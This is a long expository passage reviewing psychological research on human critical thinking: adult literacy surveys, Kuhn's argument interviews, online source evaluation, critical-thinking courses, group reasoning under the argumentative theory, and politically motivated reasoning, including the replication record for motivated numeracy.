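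Scores differ a great deal between countries. Finland and Japan average 276 points and Chile averages 218. In Japan 11 per cent of adults score at Level 1 or below, compared with 56 per cent in Chile. Finland has the largest share of adults at Level 4, 13 per cent, while six countries, including Italy and Korea, have fewer than 1 per cent. Differences within countries are larger. In the average country, the cutoff for the top tenth of adults is 119 points above the cutoff for the bottom tenth, about twice the gap between Finland and Chile.

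Some of the reading questions come closer to testing critical thinking, because people must judge whether one piece of text gives a reason to believe another. In the easiest, they read five reviews of photo apps and say which change would make one of the reviews more credible. About three-quarters of adults score high enough to have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting it right. In a much harder question, people read an advertisement listing the advantages of online training and an employee's account of taking such a course, then pick out the advantages that the employee's experience supports. Only about 12 per cent of adults score high enough to have the same chance on that one. Similarly, in numeracy, about 14 per cent of adults reach the level of a question about how long an electric car would take to recoup its higher price through cheaper running costs.

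Most adults can recognise what makes a source more believable when they are given options to choose from, but few can reliably check a list of claims against a page of testimony. Anyone comparing a politician's promises with a newspaper report has to do similar things. Neither task involves a trick, so the low scores are harder to dismiss than failures on the Linda problem.

Scores rise steeply with education. According to the OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults*, 61 per cent of adults who did not finish upper secondary school fall below Level 2 in literacy, compared with 30 per cent of those who finished it and went no further and 13 per cent of those with a degree or similar qualification. Schooling probably explains some of this difference, but people who read well also tend to stay in education longer. Immigrants' scores also depend on how well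 they know the local language. The OECD gives the example of a British citizen in France who reads poorly in French but very well in English.

### Defending an opinion

Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, asked people to defend their own opinions rather than solve set problems. Kuhn (1993), in *Science as Argument*, summarises her interviews with 160 people, from 14-year-olds to people in their sixties, chosen to balance men and women, and people with and without a college education. They said what they thought caused prisoners to return to crime, children to fail at school, and people to be unemployed. The interviewer then asked how they knew, what someone who disagreed might say, what evidence would prove them wrong, and how they would reply.

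Kuhn counted evidence as genuine if it was distinct from the theory and bore on whether the theory was correct, even if it wasn't convincing. For instance, someone who blames reoffending on unemployment could point out that former prisoners with jobs reoffend less, or say that it would support the theory if they did. One participant thought that prisoners reoffend because they miss the care and attention they had in prison. Asked for evidence, she said that prisoners feel secure inside and that people outside reject them. Kuhn calls this pseudoevidence, which describes how a cause might work without giving any reason to think that it does.

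On each topic, about 40 per cent of participants offered genuine evidence and about 60 per cent could think of an alternative theory. Only 16 per cent gave genuine evidence consistently. In *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, a review of the book that reports the full study, Baron (1992) puts the success rate at about half in each category, including counterarguments and rebuttals. People were better at rebutting someone else's theory than at arguing against their own. Their confidence was unrelated to the quality of their evidence, and most believed they had proved their case.

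Kuhn also gave participants inconclusive evidence, such as a study of 25 prisoners with no comparison group, in which three experts each found signs of a different cause. Most people thought it supported their own theory. When asked what the study showed, many answered as if they had been asked whether their theory was true. Kuhn's explanation is that they had never separated these two questions. People who treat a theory simply as a description of how things are have no reason to ask what would count against it.

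The college group did better on every measure, by around 25 percentage points. But age made almost no difference, and Kuhn had grouped the teenagers by whether they were heading for college. Baron concludes that early schooling or family background matters, and that most students improve little at high school or college. Five teachers did no better than other people on school failure, and five parole officers did no better on crime, but a real advantage could easily go undetected in groups of five. Five graduate students in philosophy succeeded on every question.

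Baron thinks Kuhn was sometimes too strict, because a description of how a cause works can be real evidence. If someone claims that electromagnetic fields cause cancer, it matters whether living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. He also notes that in a criminal trial, offering another account of events can be a strong argument for the defence. Kuhn gave only partial credit for an alternative theory when she had asked for evidence against the original one. She replies to the first point that plausible theories often turn out to be false. In *How Do People Know*, she collects studies showing that people generally find an explanation of how something happens more persuasive than data showing that two things go together.

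Kuhn also accepted hypothetical evidence, so participants did not need to know the reoffending statistics. They only had to say what sort of fact would support their view, and more than half could not. Her result is therefore fairly robust evidence of what people say when a stranger questions them, but weaker evidence of whether their opinions are any good, since someone can hold a true belief for sound reasons they have forgotten or never put into words.

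One of Kuhn's scoring rules fits poorly with her later work. Some participants came up with an alternative theory but accepted it alongside their own, saying, "That could be part of it, too." Kuhn counted this as a failure to imagine a rival to their theory. But unemployment and school failure do have several causes, so the answer was often right. Kuhn later became concerned with the opposite mistake, explaining an outcome by a single cause when several are at work. In *Developing multivariable thinkers* (2015), she and her colleagues tried to teach young adolescents to consider several causes together.

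### Judging websites

In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2019), Joel Breakstone, Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford University tested how 3,446 American high-school students judged online material when they were free to search the internet. One task used an anonymous video that claimed to show voter fraud in the United States but came from Russia. Fifty-two per cent of the students called it strong evidence of fraud, and only three students tracked down its source. In another task, 96 per cent failed to consider why a climate website's ties to the fossil fuel industry might make it less trustworthy.

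The students could have checked the video, but hardly any did. Wineburg and Sarah McGrew found a similar problem among much better-educated people. They watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names misled them. The historians' doctoral training had taught them to read documents closely, which was the wrong strategy for a site designed to look respectable. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out what other sources said about the site. Schools can teach this habit, called lateral reading, and *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) examines how students reason during such lessons.

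Hossain and Jabbari (2026), in *‘Reading between the lies’*, studied a far larger group, 232,901 teenagers in 49 countries who took the OECD's 2022 school tests. They combined answers about checking accuracy, comparing sources and sharing unverified material into an index of resistance to misinformation. Better readers scored higher on it. Richer students also scored higher than poorer ones, but this gap was largest among the weakest readers and was not statistically significant among the strongest. Jabbari's explanation, reported by Schoenherr (2026) in *Strong reading skills may help teens resist misinformation*, is that richer students can also rely on parents who discuss the news and on better access to credible sources, so poorer students depend more on their own reading.

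Schoenherr's article, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, where Jabbari works, says that better readers can spot misinformation more easily. That is plausible, but the study cannot establish it, because the teenagers described their own habits and were not tested on spotting misinformation. Good readers may just be better at recognising which answers look good. When researchers give people headlines to judge, education is only weakly linked to how well they tell true ones from false. Nearly a third of the teenagers admitted to having shared made-up information without saying that it was made up. That figure may be more telling, since people have little reason to invent an unflattering answer.

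### Whether teaching helps

Students' critical thinking seems to improve at college. Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel pooled 71 studies in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016) and estimated a gain of 0.59 standard deviations over four years. A gain of that size would lift an average student above about 72 per cent of their classmates' starting scores. Some of it may come from growing older, which most of these studies can't rule out because they have no comparison group of young people who did not go to college.

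Experiments that compare taught and untaught students show smaller effects. Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results in *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (2015) and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations from instruction in critical thinking. Discussion and realistic problems seemed to help most. Training aimed at particular biases has not done much better. Briefly's *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* describes a review of 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 students. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers call the effects modest.

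Younger pupils can benefit too. Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander (2026), in *Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills*, found that primary-school children consulted more sources after brief lessons. ScienceBlog describes a much longer programme run by Kuhn. For three years, 48 pupils debated social issues in pairs, anticipating their opponents' arguments and preparing rebuttals, while 23 others had more conventional lessons. By the end, the debaters' essays more often dealt with both sides of a question.

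The largest lasting effects come from a course at Florida State University. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students who took it with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The course taught five rules:

- Do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Ignore costs that nobody can recover.
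- Compare an option with the best alternative.
- Do not expect independent chance events to even out.

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. To show why alternatives matter, he described someone who may keep one of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. Students readily agreed that this was foolish and committed to the rule. They spent the rest of the term trying to spot harder cases where it applied, with rhymes such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses" to help them remember the rules. When they missed a case, the teacher reminded them of the easy one.

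Bishop and colleagues tested the students by showing them short arguments that broke the rules. One argument was that crime had fallen by 3 per cent after a new law, so the law must have worked. The students rated how strong a reason each argument gave for its conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason), so lower ratings are better. The end-of-term figures cover all 397 students, and the later figures cover the 94 who answered new questions 16 months afterwards.

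| Rule broken | End of term: trained | End of term: untrained | 16 months later: trained | 16 months later: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Regression to the mean | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Sunk costs | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Opportunity costs | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.15 | 2.66 | 1.86 | 2.52 |

Before the course, both groups thought the first four arguments gave moderate or strong reasons. They already rejected the gambler's fallacy, so the course had little to teach them about it. Bishop (2026), in *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students*, puts the average advantage on the other four rules at about 1.4 standard deviations at the end of term and almost 1 across all three rounds of testing. In the last round, after 16 months, the gap ranged from about 0.6 standard deviations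 for regression to the mean to about 1.5 for opportunity costs. Bishop and colleagues say that successful training against biases usually has an effect of about 0.5, and that researchers seldom check for it after more than a few weeks.

Bishop and colleagues included two good arguments to check whether training had improved students' judgement or only made them more sceptical of every argument. In one of the good arguments, crime had fallen by 3 per cent in the country with the new law and by only 1 per cent in similar countries without it. Trained students also rated the good arguments slightly lower. After 16 months they rated the good argument about opportunity costs at 5.57, compared with 6.27 in the other group. That difference is much smaller than the one for the bad argument, so general scepticism explains little of the improvement.

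The follow-up is the weakest part of the study. Fewer than a quarter of the students replied, and only 28 of those who did had taken the course. Those who remembered it best, or liked it most, may have been more willing to answer. Students also chose their own classes, although the two groups started with similar scores. Each test had only one question per rule, always in the same format, and one of the researchers had taught the course. An earlier study of 395 students had similar results up to 19 weeks after the term ended, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not remove these problems.

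One of the questions also has a debatable answer. It told students that a contract would cost them $50,000 more than it brought in over the next year. The answer marked correct was that this gave at best a weak reason not to sign, because every alternative might be worse. Most people would assume that they could decline and lose nothing, in which case the loss is an excellent reason. A trained student would recognise an opportunity-cost question and rate the reason as weak, but a sensible person who had never taken the course might not, so part of the measured improvement may be familiarity with what the teacher wanted.

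A reader of Bishop's article raised a broader version of this objection, that the students had learnt the course content rather than a general ability to think critically. Bishop replied that the questions concerned everyday arguments, such as whether past losses justify continuing a war. That is a fair answer to the charge that the course was useful only for its own exam, but it does not show that the students would notice the same mistake in a speech by a politician they admire.

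### Skill that goes unused

Florida State University (2026) announced that the course prompts students to avoid these biases in their personal and professional lives, but nobody observed the students in those settings. In every test, students were told to judge how well the facts supported an argument's conclusion, an instruction people rarely get outside a classroom.

Bishop's account of the course suggests this gap matters. He says that students mostly know the rules already but apply them inconsistently. Nearly everyone can see that getting a spot the day after eating chocolate does not prove that chocolate causes acne. But the same person may accept an equally weak argument about capital punishment because it suits their politics. A single test score cannot show this difference between competence and performance.

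Scores can also be too low. Adults in the OECD survey gain nothing by solving the fertiliser problem, and some may give up when they would persist if their own crop depended on it. A small payment made errors on the Linda problem much rarer, so effort can matter a lot. The OECD advises caution about Poland's results because many people there answered in unusual patterns. Unfamiliar content adds to the difficulty, since a gardener may know how to choose a fertiliser but never have seen the survey's interactive tool.

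On the other hand, a test makes good judgement easier by putting the relevant facts on the screen and making clear that there is something to work out. The Stanford students had to decide for themselves to look up the video, and almost none of them found its source, even though they could use the internet.

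## Experiments on judging other people's arguments

Most of the tests described so far make people find an answer or an argument by themselves. In ordinary life, people also have to judge other people's answers and the reasons given for them. They are better at this, at least when the reasons are short and they can check them. In one experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test, students gave up a wrong answer nearly half the time after reading a good argument against it, and never gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument against it.

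### The argumentative theory

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think psychologists have mostly tested reasoning in the wrong setting. According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved so that people could exchange arguments. *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) compares testing how people reason alone to judging human hands by having people walk on them. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025) calls the theory interactionist and contrasts it with dual-process theories, in which slow thinking exists to correct the mistakes of fast thinking.

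The theory starts from the problem that people learn a great deal from others who may be lying or mistaken. Listeners who relied on trust alone would have to reject many useful claims from people they don't know well. Arguments help because listeners can check them. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who is about to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he just tells her to take line B, but she will probably listen if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. She still has to trust him about the breakdown, but she can judge for herself whether it is a good reason to take line B.

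If reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, people should reason differently when they speak and when they listen. Speakers want to convince, so they should mostly look for reasons that support their own side, a tendency called myside bias. They should also be lazy about the quality of their arguments, because a mediocre argument may well succeed, and if it fails, they can use the listener's objection to fix it. That takes less effort than anticipating every objection. Listeners should be more demanding, because a bad argument could mislead them, but they should still accept good arguments, or they would gain nothing by listening.

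The weak evidence people gave in Kuhn's interviews fits this account of speakers, but it would also fit people being bad at reasoning. The two theories make different predictions about listeners. If people can't tell good reasons from bad, arguments for wrong answers should persuade them as often as arguments for right ones, and groups should settle on whichever answer is most popular or most confidently defended. Mercier and Sperber predict that good arguments will usually persuade people, and that discussion will help most when people disagree but all want the right answer.

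### Arguments against one's own answer

Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 42 students in Paris. After answering each question, the students read another student's argument and could change their answer. They switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and read an argument for the right answer, and in none of the 35 cases where they were right and read an argument for the wrong one. The arguments were printed and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious", so the other student's confidence could not have swayed them.

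A larger experiment used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

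Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right one after reading an argument for it, and 62 of them could then explain why it was right. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle from the start switched to the wrong answer. People who were very sure of their wrong answer gave it up about as often as people who were less sure. Trouche and colleagues also altered the puzzle so that the answer really was impossible to determine, and showed people the old argument for "yes" next to an argument for the correct answer. Only one person in 26 accepted the old argument, so it had originally persuaded people by its logic, not just its wording.

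These results are evidence against general incompetence, although more than half of the people with wrong answers kept them. On some problems, people also prefer the worse argument. In the Linda experiment, most students preferred the argument from resemblance to the one from logic. Trouche and colleagues discuss similar failures with base rates and suggest that people can't recognise a good argument if it depends on a concept they have never learnt, such as Bayes' theorem. That may explain the failures with base rates but not the Linda result, since everyone understands that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

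Distrust of a speaker may affect how people judge an argument less than one would expect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which equally strong arguments were attributed to highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people rated them. But in 2016 Mercier listed as an open question whether distrust or prior beliefs distort people's judgement of an argument when they first hear it.

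### People's own arguments in disguise

People may be stricter with other people's arguments only because those arguments are worse. To rule this out, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own arguments without knowing it. They asked 237 Americans to solve five short logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's.

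About half of the participants later said that they had noticed. The others rejected their own argument 56 per cent of the time. They were not simply being contrary, since they rejected 66 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers but 41 per cent of those for right answers. The share with the right answer on that problem rose from 41 to 62 per cent. Part of this rise was automatic, because the researchers had told everyone who was wrong that they had given the right answer, and anyone who kept that answer improved. If participants had rejected good and bad arguments equally often, the share would still have reached about 51 per cent, and their ability to tell the arguments apart accounts for the rest of the rise.

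A second look at the problem might have been enough to improve people's answers, so in another experiment 174 people gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification and could change their answer. Writing the justification didn't help. Those who later missed the switch had changed 24 per cent of their right answers and 20 per cent of their wrong ones at this stage. When their own arguments were presented as someone else's, they rejected 43 per cent of those for right answers and 69 per cent of those for wrong ones.

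Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that people who missed the switch may just not have been paying much attention. Those who noticed it had done better on the problem, so the results come from the weaker half of the sample. But inattention alone would not make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones, and it is, if anything, encouraging that the weaker reasoners could tell the difference.

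Trouche and colleagues think the strictness comes from disagreeing with the conclusion. People are also lenient towards someone else's argument when they already like its conclusion. A speaker who tells an audience what it wants to hear will therefore face much less scrutiny than one who tries to change its mind.

### How a right answer spreads

People are much more likely to solve the selection task, a card puzzle, when they discuss it with others. David Moshman and Molly Geil had students attempt it in small groups in 1998. Trouche and colleagues report that 70 to 80 per cent succeeded, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of people working alone.

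A group is more likely than one person to include somebody who already knows the answer, but this can't explain the whole improvement. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of solving the puzzle alone, 41 per cent of groups of five will include at least one solver. With a 20 per cent chance, 67 per cent will. Even at the higher rate, and with every solver convincing everyone else, the groups would have done slightly worse than they did. Some groups must have worked out the answer together, and Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), note that this happened in Moshman and Geil's study.

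When Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave the marriage puzzle to students in Switzerland, 22 per cent solved it alone and 63 per cent after discussing it in groups of three to five. Eleven of the groups they analysed included someone who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer, including four in which the most confident member had been wrong. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the students solved two new puzzles of the same kind on their own, including one where the correct answer was that it was impossible to tell. Many had learnt how to solve the puzzle, but others had apparently only accepted the answer.

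For a right answer to spread through a larger group, people who have only just accepted it must pass it on. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave the bat-and-ball problem and the marriage puzzle to 226 students in Lyon, in 12 groups averaging 19 people. Students in half of the groups could talk to their neighbours, while those in the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers. Right answers spread quickly when students could talk, even in a group of 24 where only three people started with the right answer. When students could only look, right answers increased no faster than when everyone worked alone. In one group that was allowed to talk, nobody had the right answer at the start and nobody found it.

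Claidière and colleagues also passed written arguments for the right answer to the marriage puzzle along chains of eight people. The arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning, because people rebuilt the reasoning in their own words. In a follow-up, some people read an incomplete argument that said little more than that Linda's marital status didn't matter. It convinced only 22 per cent of those who had been wrong, but most of the people it convinced went on to write out the full argument. However, the researchers chose which arguments to pass on and always picked complete and correct ones, so the chains show that a good argument can stay convincing when retold, but not that it would beat a catchier bad one.

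Other people's opinions had little effect without an argument. Nobody changed their answer after learning that 45 out of 50 previous participants disagreed with them. When the researchers told people the right answer without an argument, 39 per cent of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78 per cent when the researchers included an argument. Only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer without an argument could explain it, so most of them had no argument to pass on to others.

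Claidière and colleagues used a simple model to study how far an argument could spread this way. In each generation, 10 per cent of people work out the answer alone. The rest hear $n$ arguments chosen at random from the previous generation. If at least one is correct, they have a probability $T$ of accepting it and being able to pass it on. The share $p$ of people who have the correct argument then settles where

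$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,T\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

If $T$ is 0.5, $p$ is 18 per cent when people hear one argument each and about 49 per cent when they hear three. So most people can still be wrong if they rarely hear an argument, even when it convinces half of those who hear it.

People don't expect discussion to help this much. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015), in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, ran six studies in which people solved the selection task and estimated how well others would do alone and in groups. Participants included Americans, Indians, Japanese people, European managers and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much working in a group helps, even after the researchers had explained the answer or participants had solved the task in a group themselves. Mercier and colleagues worry that people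 will therefore make too little use of institutions that depend on discussion.

### Whether reasoning evolved for arguing

None of these experiments tests what happened in human evolution, and people could learn the same habits from experience. A child who argues every day soon finds out that a quick excuse often works and that other people's excuses may be false. Mercier replies that the skills appear very early and in different cultures. Three-year-olds are more likely to believe someone who says a dog went one way because they saw it go there than someone whose only reason is that it went that way. Discussion also improves reasoning among adults in a traditional Maya community. But three-year-olds have already had plenty of practice at talking, and people argue in every culture, so early and widespread skills don't rule out learning.

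Other researchers give culture a larger role. Massolo and Traversi cite the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks people build many of their mental tools from a modest genetic "starter kit" and pass them on through culture. They also cite the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who traces deductive logic to practices of debate. Someone could also accept that reasoning evolved for use in groups but hold that its purpose was to improve what people know, with persuasion as a means to that end. On that view, one-sidedness is a useful division of labour, in which each person looks for arguments on one side and the others check them.

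Mercier and Sperber's explanation is plausible, but the experiments give little reason to prefer it to these alternatives. The practical question of whether people can judge arguments doesn't depend on which explanation is right. When the Paris students read an argument against their answer, they gave up nearly half of their wrong answers and none of their right ones.

### Where discussion helps less

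The puzzles in these experiments have answers that one person can prove to another in a sentence or two. Discussion usually helps less when answers are harder to prove. Mercier compares groups with individuals across many tasks. Groups do up to about three times as well as individuals on puzzles with provable answers, but at most about 30 per cent better on tasks such as detecting lies, forecasting and medical diagnosis.

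In the table, the figures for the puzzles and arithmetic problems are the share of participants who answered correctly, and the figures for the syllogisms are average scores.

| Task | Participants | Alone | With discussion | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage puzzle | Swiss students | 22% | 63% | Trouche and colleagues |
| Machines making objects | French 10-year-olds | 7% | 31% | Trouche and colleagues |
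| Textbook arithmetic | French 10-year-olds | 13% | 61% | Trouche and colleagues |
| Buying and selling a stamp | French 10-year-olds | 25% | 56% | Trouche and colleagues |
| Syllogisms about facts | Argentine students | 71% | 78% | Massolo and Traversi |
| Syllogisms about abortion | Argentine students | 67% | 77% | Massolo and Traversi |

The children improved least on the problem about machines, mainly because 17 of the 23 groups had no member who had already solved it, and only one of those groups found the answer. On the stamp problem, 13 groups had a member with the right answer, but five of those groups chose a wrong one, often because a more confident child defended it.

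In the syllogism studies, students had to say whether a conclusion followed logically from its premises. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so there was less room to improve, but discussion also removed a smaller share of the errors, between a quarter and a third compared with about half on the marriage puzzle. When only one member of a group had judged a factual syllogism correctly, the group reached the right answer just 27 per cent of the time. Many of those lone members had probably guessed, and so couldn't explain why their answer was right.

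With the syllogisms about abortion, groups tended to follow the majority. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members may have argued about abortion instead of logic, but they call this explanation highly speculative. Also, 92 per cent of their students supported abortion rights, so few groups contained real disagreement.

Groups also waste information when members don't share what they know, which leaves the others with fewer arguments to judge. In a well-known 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. One candidate was the best overall, but each member had read about only some of his strengths, so he looked worse to each of them than he really was. The members could have discovered this by pooling what they knew, but they talked mostly about facts they had all read and usually chose someone else.

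Moshman later acknowledged that groups can be less rational than their members. One example is group polarisation, in which people who already lean the same way come out of a discussion with more extreme views. The argumentative theory predicts this, because people who agree produce reasons for one side only and have no motive to examine them closely. Becoming more confident isn't always a mistake, since a person who hears a good new reason for a belief should hold it more firmly. But two people who dislike the same politician can exchange good reasons for their opinion without either of them thinking of a reason against it.

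## Experiments on political bias in weighing evidence

People who only talk to their own side may never hear the evidence against their view, and might misread it if they did. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested for such misreading by showing the same evidence to people on opposite sides of a political dispute. They have found that political sympathies often affect how people read evidence, though usually modestly. Later experiments have mostly failed to support the more alarming claims that people who are good with numbers are the most biased and that correcting a false belief tends to strengthen it.

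### Reaching the conclusion one wants

The social psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Motivated reasoning is reasoning driven by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, such as that one's party is right or one's habits are healthy. Kunda argued that people need to justify the conclusion they want in a way they think would convince an impartial observer, so they search their memories for supporting facts and look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. If they still can't make a convincing case, they give up the conclusion.

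Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe an experiment in which Kunda found both the bias and its limits. Women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking among women to a disease. They rated the research more negatively than men and lighter coffee drinkers did, but they also became considerably more inclined to think that they might get the disease. Asking only for their opinion of the research would have suggested that they had dismissed it.

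### The death-penalty study

The best-known experiment on political bias has this weakness. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

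One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half of the students, the before-and-after study favoured the death penalty, and for the other half the comparison of neighbours did, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, and they readily found faults in the other. By the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents more hostile to it.

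The researchers asked the students how much their views had changed, instead of measuring those views in the same way before and after. This weakens the conclusion many writers have drawn from the experiment, that balanced evidence drives people further apart. A student who has just spent half an hour finding fault with the other side's study may feel more strongly without having changed position. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, participants also reported becoming more extreme, but direct comparisons of their attitudes before and after did not show this shift.

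The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read both studies. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock added random assignment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), which covers gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found that people generally moved towards the evidence they had read, whichever side they had started on. The students in the 1979 experiment probably did rate the evidence in a biased way, but reading it probably didn't polarise them.

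### The skin-cream problem

People can disagree about how good a study is, so ratings of quality are a poor way to catch mistakes. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues instead used a problem with a right answer. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), they showed 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional experiment and asked what it had found. Some read about a new cream for skin rashes. They learnt that rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, then saw how many patients had improved with and without the cream.

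The first two columns of the table below give the numbers from one version. Yu and Opfer (2024) reused this version in an experiment reported in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Participants had to work out the last two columns themselves.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
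| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Most people conclude that the cream works. They may notice that 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, but this ignores how many people recover without the cream. Or they may notice that 223 people got better with the cream and only 107 without it, but more than twice as many people used the cream in the first place. The right method is to compare the share who improved in each group:

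$$\frac{223}{223+75} \approx 0.748 \qquad \frac{107}{107+21} \approx 0.836$$

People who used the cream were less likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts led to the wrong answer. For other participants, they swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed the cream working.

The remaining participants saw these numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. Participants were asked only whether crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, which they could work out from the table. They did not have to judge whether the bans had caused any change, which a careful reader might doubt because the cities with bans were not chosen at random.

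Across all versions, 59 per cent of participants answered wrongly, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, which is skill with numbers and a disposition to use it, with a nine-question test on which the average score was 3.7. People with higher scores did much better on the skin-cream problem. About 75 per cent of the top tenth answered that problem correctly, compared with only 57 per cent of the top tenth on the gun-control problem.

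Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had scored seven on the numeracy test with people who had scored three. The difference between the two groups depended on which political side the right answer favoured.

| Participant | What the table showed | Advantage of high numeracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Crime fell with a ban (welcome) | 32 |
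| Conservative Republican | Crime rose with a ban (welcome) | 21 |
| Liberal Democrat | Crime rose with a ban (unwelcome) | 11 |
| Conservative Republican | Crime fell with a ban (unwelcome) | 3 |

The margins of error for the two unwelcome results were wide enough to include no advantage. Among people with low numeracy, those given a welcome result were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those given an unwelcome one. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues called this pattern motivated numeracy.

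They attribute this to selective effort. A Democrat who glances at a table and thinks it shows that crime fell after the ban expected that result, and so sees no reason to check. If the table seems to show that crime rose, the Democrat looks again, and someone good with numbers then finds that the first impression was wrong. Someone bad with numbers may also look again, but won't find the mistake.

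Kahan and colleagues think this behaviour is rational for the individual. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. They conclude that better education in science and critical reasoning can't be expected to end such disputes, because people would use their new skills to defend their side. They also stress that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example.

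Even in the original data, the evidence that numeracy made the division worse was fairly weak. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as low as 4.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), an early attempt at replication, found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that it was stronger among numerate people. Kahan objected that its sample was much smaller, with few conservatives and too little variety in numeracy. Their email exchange appears in *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a word other than "replication", while Sloman stood by their report. Kahan was right that a study with these limits couldn't settle the matter.

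Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a test to meet these objections. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel that a research organisation had drawn at random from the national population. One of Kahan's co-authors agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They kept the original numbers but assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

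People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, with a margin of error of about four points. Numeracy helped people equally whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, the advantage of a welcome answer was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though the difference could have been chance. Taxation was the only topic where the advantage was larger among the more numerate, as Kahan found, and chance could explain that too.

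Other attempts have had similar results. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, from Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Emil Persson and colleagues ran one of the mixed replications in 2021, with 3,000 participants and an analysis plan published in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, Persson's team found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political differences.

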